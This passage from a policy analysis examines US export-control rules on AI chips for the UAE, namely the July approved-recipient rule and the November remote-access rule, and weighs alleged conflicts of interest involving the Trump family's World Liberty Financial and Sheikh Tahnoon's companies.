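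Part 744 of the EAR still limits users and uses, even for approved recipients. These limits carry legal penalties, unlike G42's voluntary monitoring, but many of the limits depend on what the exporter knows. Egan and colleagues advised companies to continue full checks of the parties, the intended use and sanctions, even for approved recipients. In practice, the July rule moved the first review of a sale from BIS to the seller, who earns money if the sale goes ahead.

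### Critics and supporters of the July rule

Just Security, one of the critics, complained that Washington obtained no new security commitments. The published rule is consistent with that complaint, since BIS relied on the UAE's promise to protect American technology and added no duty that would hold G42 to it.

Supporters answer that the important concessions came earlier. Helberg told Congress in February that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its Chinese ties. In July the Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, dismissed the warnings about a route to China, and Core42's chief executive also defended the rule. Both represent parties that benefit from the rule, and Helberg had helped build the partnership he was defending.

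A better argument for the rule is that a country that depends on American chips has a strong incentive to keep Washington satisfied. G42's removal of Huawei equipment suggests that this incentive works. But G42 removed it while it still needed licenses, so the argument is also a reason to keep some means of checking.

### The November rule on remote access

Four months after the UAE rule, the administration closed much of the gap for rented chips with a new rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026),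 in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS still has to enforce the rule, and its decision to name Treasury and the National Security Council so prominently suggests that it may not have been enthusiastic.

The rule took effect on November 19 and added § 744.24 to the EAR. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The rule covers such data centers "wherever located", although Johnson described it as applying to data centers in the embargoed countries.

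"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that the Diffusion Rule used for its country caps. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s at the conversion rate behind those caps, or roughly 150 to 250 of the newer GB300s, which would fill two to four racks. Stargate UAE's first stage should provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, so a Chinese customer would reach the limit by using about 0.3% of that capacity.

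Splitting a customer's work between buildings does not necessarily avoid the limit. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule counts "linked data centers" together, which are sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. This could matter in the UAE, where officials are considering spreading most of the planned campus across the country.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. Wiley described computing power provided to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster wrote of "companies". If each customer has its own limit, a data center could serve a hundred small Chinese firms without a license. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and cloud companies will surely ask it to clarify this point.

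The license requirement also applies after delivery. If a data center later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator has to get a license. The rule still applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server.

Data centers that already served such customers before the rule's publication have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster added that BIS had made "contestable" claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal, so operators may have to defend old contracts as well as new ones. Shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day allowance.

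The rule is milder than it first appears, for two reasons. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent a large cluster for that purpose, but the operator must make sure that the customer does not train a general AI model on it. Second, officials will review applications case by case. When a Chinese-owned company wants to own chips outside China, they instead start from a presumption of denial, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January policy. A Chinese company in Abu Dhabi thus has a better chance of renting chips than of buying them.

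The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

### What it changes in the UAE

The remote-access restriction in § 744.24 applies in full in the UAE, even though the UAE is not one of the five countries. Because the restriction is in part 744, it applies even to approved recipients such as Microsoft and Core42.

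| Transaction in the UAE | Before November 19 | Since November 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Core42 rents 100 GB300s to one Chinese company | Generally no license | Generally no license, if it has no other such customers |
| Core42 or Microsoft rents 1,000 GB300s to a Chinese company to train an AI model | Generally no license | License needed, with case-by-case review |
| A Chinese company rents the same 1,000 chips for a commercial recommender system | Generally no license | Exempt from the new requirement |
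| A Chinese-owned company buys chips for its own use | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed |
| An unlisted Emirati bank buys chips | License needed | License apparently still needed |

"Generally" covers a restriction that BIS had already announced in May 2025, on training AI models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

The bank may no longer need a license for the most powerful chips. Its license requirement for them rested on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide provision, which the November rule rescinded. The older requirement that replaced it covers country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and the UAE is no longer in any of them. But BIS described the licensing for the five new countries as additional to "the current license requirements", which suggests that it meant to keep the UAE's in place. An exporter with an unlisted customer in Dubai should still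 check the amended § 742.6, or ask BIS, to find out whether it needs a license.

For approved companies, the main change is that responsibility now extends beyond the seller. Nvidia must ask what G42 plans to do with the chips, and G42 must keep checking its customers, including who indirectly owns or controls them, for as long as it runs the chips. G42's monitoring system could help it comply. Stargate UAE is not known to be running yet, so the February deadline matters mainly for older data centers in the country that may have Chinese customers.

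A Chinese company will still be able to get some access by staying below the limit, or by moving its headquarters and parent company to a country outside D:5. It can also use a front company, though that would break the rule if the operator knew. None of these methods requires smuggling chips, and a customer could accumulate a useful amount of capacity by renting in several countries.

The new rule also does little about know-how. It restricts computing power, so it would not stop a G42 engineer from sharing an Emirati-developed design with a Chinese partner. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's control on AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. BIS had never enforced that control, but it was written for the situation Stargate UAE will create, in which some of the most valuable American models may run on computers abroad.

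Washington has a stronger threat against the UAE than it had in July. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed import restrictions, new chip licensing and a lower export-control status as possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has more to lose from a downgrade than Malaysia does, because it has only just reached A:5. But American officials would first have to find out that a Chinese company was renting the chips, and for license-free shipments they now depend heavily on what G42 and the American cloud companies choose to show them.

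## Did the Trump family's business with the UAE influence the rule?

No public evidence shows that the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon caused the July rule, but the conflict of interest is well documented. A firm tied to Tahnoon bought nearly half of the family's main crypto company, and BIS, whose leaders answer to the president, later gave Tahnoon's AI companies better access to chips than it gave any other Emirati business. The official reasons for the rule explain its sentence about MGX less well than any other part.

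### The sale of 49% of World Liberty Financial

Donald Trump, his sons and Steve Witkoff launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Witkoff, a longtime friend of Trump's, later became the president's special envoy to the Middle East. Witkoff's son Zach is the company's chief executive.

On January 16, 2025, four days before the inauguration, Eric Trump signed a deal to sell 49% of World Liberty to Aryam Investment 1, which Tahnoon backed, for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later, and the company confirmed it. According to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026), the first installment was $250 million, including $187 million for Trump family entities and at least $31 million for entities linked to Witkoff's family.

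World Liberty's spokesperson, David Wachsman, said the sale was an ordinary case of a private company raising capital. But based on the reported figures, about 87% of the first installment went to the two families' entities, leaving little to invest in the company.

Trump may also have received much of the money while in office. He owns 70% of one of the family entities, according to a February letter from 15 House members published by House Oversight Democrats (2026). If that entity took the family's whole share, and Aryam split the second installment like the first, Trump's part of the $500 million would be about $262 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave almost the same figure, $263 million, in July, citing his financial disclosure for 2025. The match suggests that Aryam paid in full in 2025, with about half of the money arriving after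 the inauguration.

The sale also tied World Liberty to G42. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee said that another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working for G42.

The business relationship has since grown. In August 2026, the Journal reported that Tahnoon and co-investors also held 49% of the holding company for a bank World Liberty wants to open, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026). A federal bank regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

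### How World Liberty earned money from the Binance deal

In March 2025, MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. In early May, World Liberty announced that MGX would pay in USD1, a stablecoin World Liberty had launched that spring. Two weeks later, Trump unveiled the AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The issuer sells each coin for a dollar and holds that dollar in reserve so it can buy the coin back later. World Liberty backs USD1 with government bonds and similar safe assets, according to TechCentral.ie's *‘Spy sheikh’ from the UAE buys shares* (2026). The bonds pay interest, which the issuer normally keeps.

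MGX's $2 billion went into the reserves behind the coins that Binance received, not to the Trump family. World Liberty could earn interest on those reserves until someone redeemed the coins. Bloomberg estimated that a 4% return would bring in $80 million a year, of which the family would be entitled to about $30 million. The income depended on Binance as well as MGX, because Binance could have redeemed the coins at once. It still held more than $2 billion of them in July 2025.

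The deal also gave USD1 credibility as a new product. The total value of the coins in circulation rose from $127 million to over $2.1 billion, and had reached $4 billion by August 2026.

### What the Democrats allege

In June 2026, before the July rule, Senate Banking Democrats published a report listing ten policy actions that they said benefited the UAE. They wrote that these actions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, which is weaker than claiming that one took place.

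| Date | Action on the Democrats' list | Who else benefited, or other context |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | CFIUS approved G42's investment in Cerebras | Cerebras, which wanted to go public |
| May 8, 2025 | Treasury announced a faster review process for known foreign investors | Investors from other countries |
| May 13, 2025 | Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule | Dozens of countries and US chip companies |
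| May 13, 2025 | The State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale | US arms manufacturers |
| May 14, 2025 | The governments drafted a deal for 500,000 chips a year | US companies, which were to get four fifths of them |
| May 29, 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against Binance | The agency had already ended most of its crypto cases |
| October 22, 2025 | Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Zhao and Binance |
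| November 19, 2025 | Commerce authorized 35,000 chips for G42 | Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number |
| January 22, 2026 | MGX gained 15% of TikTok's US business | Other investors, including Oracle |
| February 23, 2026 | G42 announced its monitoring system as part of Pax Silica | This was G42's announcement, within a State Department program |

Other Democrats went further in April. In *H. Res. 1186*, a proposed House resolution, Raskin, Balint and colleagues (2026) called it an "inescapable inference" that Trump's business dealings had sped up the UAE's access to chips. They also accused Trump and Witkoff of violating the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. That accusation depends on when Trump received the money and whether a payment from Tahnoon's investment firm counts as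 one from the UAE, not on whether the money changed any policy.

On the day BIS announced the July rule, Senator Warren called it a "corrupt deal" and said Lutnick and Kessler needed to testify (Senate Banking Democrats, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). Warren pointed out that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought into the president's company, and that BIS was giving one firm license-free access to chips and promising the other favorable treatment.

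### How the administration and the companies replied

In February, Wachsman called any claim linking the World Liberty sale to the administration's chip decisions "100% false" and said neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken any part in the transaction (Bruggeman and Brennan, 2026, *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*). His denial came five months before the rule, so it covers only the earlier chip approvals.

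The White House's main defense is that there are no conflicts of interest because Trump's assets are "in a trust managed by his children." White House counsel David Warrington also said the president has no involvement in business deals that would affect his official duties. The trust is a weak safeguard because a trust can prevent a conflict only if an independent trustee runs it and the owner doesn't know what it holds. Trump's sons helped found World Liberty, and the president reports income from the company in his financial disclosures.

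Warrington told CNN that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and took no part in official matters that could affect his finances. But Witkoff still owned a stake in September 2025, four months after the two governments announced their AI partnership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Steve Witkoff Has Yet to Divest Trump-Linked Crypto Assets* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026) cited a person close to Witkoff who said he had been briefed on the G42 negotiations but was not involved in them.

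Commerce defended the rule by citing the defense partnership and the Iran war. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that he had not discussed restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the president's family. He did not say whether Lutnick had, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026). At the same hearing, Representative Bill Keating asked Kessler whether he had discussed the chip controls with Witkoff, but Kessler declined to comment.

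MGX and the UAE government do not appear to have answered the accusation publicly. The UAE Embassy welcomes an earlier chip authorization on its *AI/Tech* page but doesn't address the accusation there.

### Does the timing show influence?

Both sides had a motive, since Tahnoon wanted chips and Trump's family earned money from him. But Tahnoon was already lobbying for chips when Joe Biden was president, and he would presumably have continued even if he had not owned a share of World Liberty. The UAE is also a major investor and military partner, which gave Washington other reasons to help it.

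The Democrats' list is also selective, because it includes only decisions that helped the UAE and omits setbacks that a fair test would count. After Aryam bought its stake, G42 waited ten months for its first announced authorization, which covered far fewer chips than it had hoped for. Middle East Eye reported that officials held up sales after the May 2025 deal because of worries about China. Humain received an identical authorization on the same day as G42, though no Saudi stake in World Liberty is known.

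Some of the accusations exaggerate the May 2025 deal. The 15 House members wrote that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips, and Raskin and colleagues described a commitment to supply that many each year, but Reuters and Bloomberg had reported only a draft of the deal.

The contents of the July rule are mixed evidence on whether BIS wrote it to reward Tahnoon. The rule is less generous to his companies than a reward would likely be. The eight American companies received approvals that are broader than those for G42 and Core42 and have no expiry date, and MGX still has to apply for licenses. But G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list, and MGX is the only other Emirati company that BIS promised to favor. Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. This could simply reflect his dominance of the UAE's AI industry, since any American government that wanted to work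 with that industry would have to deal with his companies.

The way the administration reportedly made the decision is a stronger reason for suspicion. Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported in July, citing three former officials and two other people familiar with the matter, that the administration had ignored warnings from Commerce's career staff. If the sources are right, political appointees overrode expert advice. They may have done so as a favor to a business partner, or because the president wanted to reward a wartime ally and thought the staff too cautious.

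The Biden administration had no stake in World Liberty, yet its Diffusion Rule would have let G42 apply to buy hundreds of thousands of chips if it met security standards. Selling large numbers of chips to G42 is therefore not suspicious in itself. But BIS went further in the 2026 rule by removing the license requirement without writing in any security conditions. The war and the Trump administration's wish to spread American technology could explain this, but so could the family's financial interest.

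Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told ABC News that Trump might have made the same decision on the earlier chip deal without the money, but that "we've got no way to know that".

### What would count as evidence of an exchange

Direct evidence would be a message or testimony showing that someone linked the investment to chips before the sale or while BIS was writing the rule. The drafting history could also help. If the White House added G42 to the list after a conversation with someone at World Liberty, that would be much more damaging than the timing alone. If BIS officials themselves proposed adding G42 because of its security record, the accusation would be weaker.

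The price of the stake also matters, because a buyer who pays far more than a business is worth may be paying for something else. Senate Banking Democrats called the terms "uniquely favorable" to the Trump family, but World Liberty was a young company in a volatile industry, so an honest investor could also have overpaid. Investigators would want to see Aryam's own valuation and what its advisers expected to gain.

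Business ties can also influence officials without a bargain. Officials who know that Tahnoon is the president's business partner may hesitate to turn down one of his companies, even if nobody tells them to approve it. Such hesitation would leave little written evidence, so finding no explicit exchange would not fully settle whether the investment affected the rule.

### The sentence about MGX

BIS promised to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an investment firm. Most of the official reasons for the rule, such as the defense partnership and the war, concern the UAE as a country and don't explain why BIS singled out one firm. BIS made no such promise about Mubadala, another state investor, or Khazna, which develops the data centers. MGX had also given World Liberty's stablecoin its largest known piece of business. According to the 15 House members, G42 co-owns MGX, and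 the two G42 executives on World Liberty's board also sit on MGX's board.

The promise has a plausible innocent explanation. MGX specializes in AI and has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*. Its projects are likely to need chips, and BIS may have wanted to reassure the projects' other investors without giving MGX full approval. The promise is also public and not legally binding, so it would be a strange way to return a favor secretly.

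CNBC correctly reported that there is "no evidence in the rule" that the UAE's dealings with World Liberty influenced Commerce, but a published regulation would be unlikely to contain such evidence. The best way to find out is to ask who requested the sentence and why BIS agreed to it. Democrats have not clearly done so. Warren's August 5 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, contained seven questions about the rule, none of them about MGX. In their letter, Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks did not ask about the sentence either.

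### Letters, hearings and requests for investigations

Until now, Democrats have had to rely mostly on requests, because Republicans control both chambers of Congress until January 2027:

- In September 2025, Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin asked for an investigation of Witkoff and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser. They received what looked like a standard reply that December, with no commitment to investigate, according to Middle East Eye.
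- In February 2026, the 15 House members asked Commerce's acting inspector general, Duane Townsend, to examine whether outside financial interests had influenced chip licenses for the UAE. They also wanted to know who had initiated and approved the licenses, and whether career staff had objected. No findings appear to be public.
- On June 23, five senior Senate Democrats asked the Republican chairs of their committees for hearings, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Warren and other Democrats repeated the request on the day BIS announced the rule.
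- In August, Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked Lutnick whether he had discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the Trump family, and whether the White House had requested the upgrade. They wanted answers by September 2, but no reply appears to be public.

Kessler testified on July 14 at a hearing that the committee had called to discuss the BIS budget, not to investigate the rule (Kessler's prepared statement, *FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026).

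On July 23, Warren invoked the Export Control Reform Act to demand BIS documents about a different problem, loopholes in the controls on AI chips, according to Senate Banking Democrats (2026). Warren's August letter about the UAE did not invoke the act, which is a stronger tool for demanding documents.

No one appears to have sued over the rule. A lawsuit would face a serious obstacle, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge regulations in court.

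### What the Democrats' midterm victory changes

Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats in November (Mesa, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, 2026). From January, they can schedule hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican support. Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, said of witnesses who refuse to testify voluntarily, "that's what subpoenas were invented for" (Raw Story, *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble*, 2026).

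On November 18, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia, demanded that Eric Trump preserve all records related to World Liberty and other family businesses. The letter, published by House Oversight Democrats, did not mention the UAE rule. In late November, World Liberty's main cryptocurrency, which is separate from the USD1 stablecoin, lost more than 60% of its value in a day. Outside investors have lost an estimated $1.84 billion, while the family has made about $1.6 billion from the company. Congressional hearings may therefore focus as much on those losses as on chips.

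Subpoenas could produce the sale contract, board records and messages between World Liberty and G42. It would be harder to get documents from the White House, which can claim executive privilege, or from Tahnoon, a foreign official in Abu Dhabi. Court fights could also take years. House Democrats subpoenaed Trump's accounting firm in 2019 and did not settle the case until 2022.

Democrats will have less power to reverse the rule. *'Lawyer up'* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Trump can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators. They have more leverage over the next decision, because they can question Lutnick and Kessler under oath before G42's approval expires on April 6.
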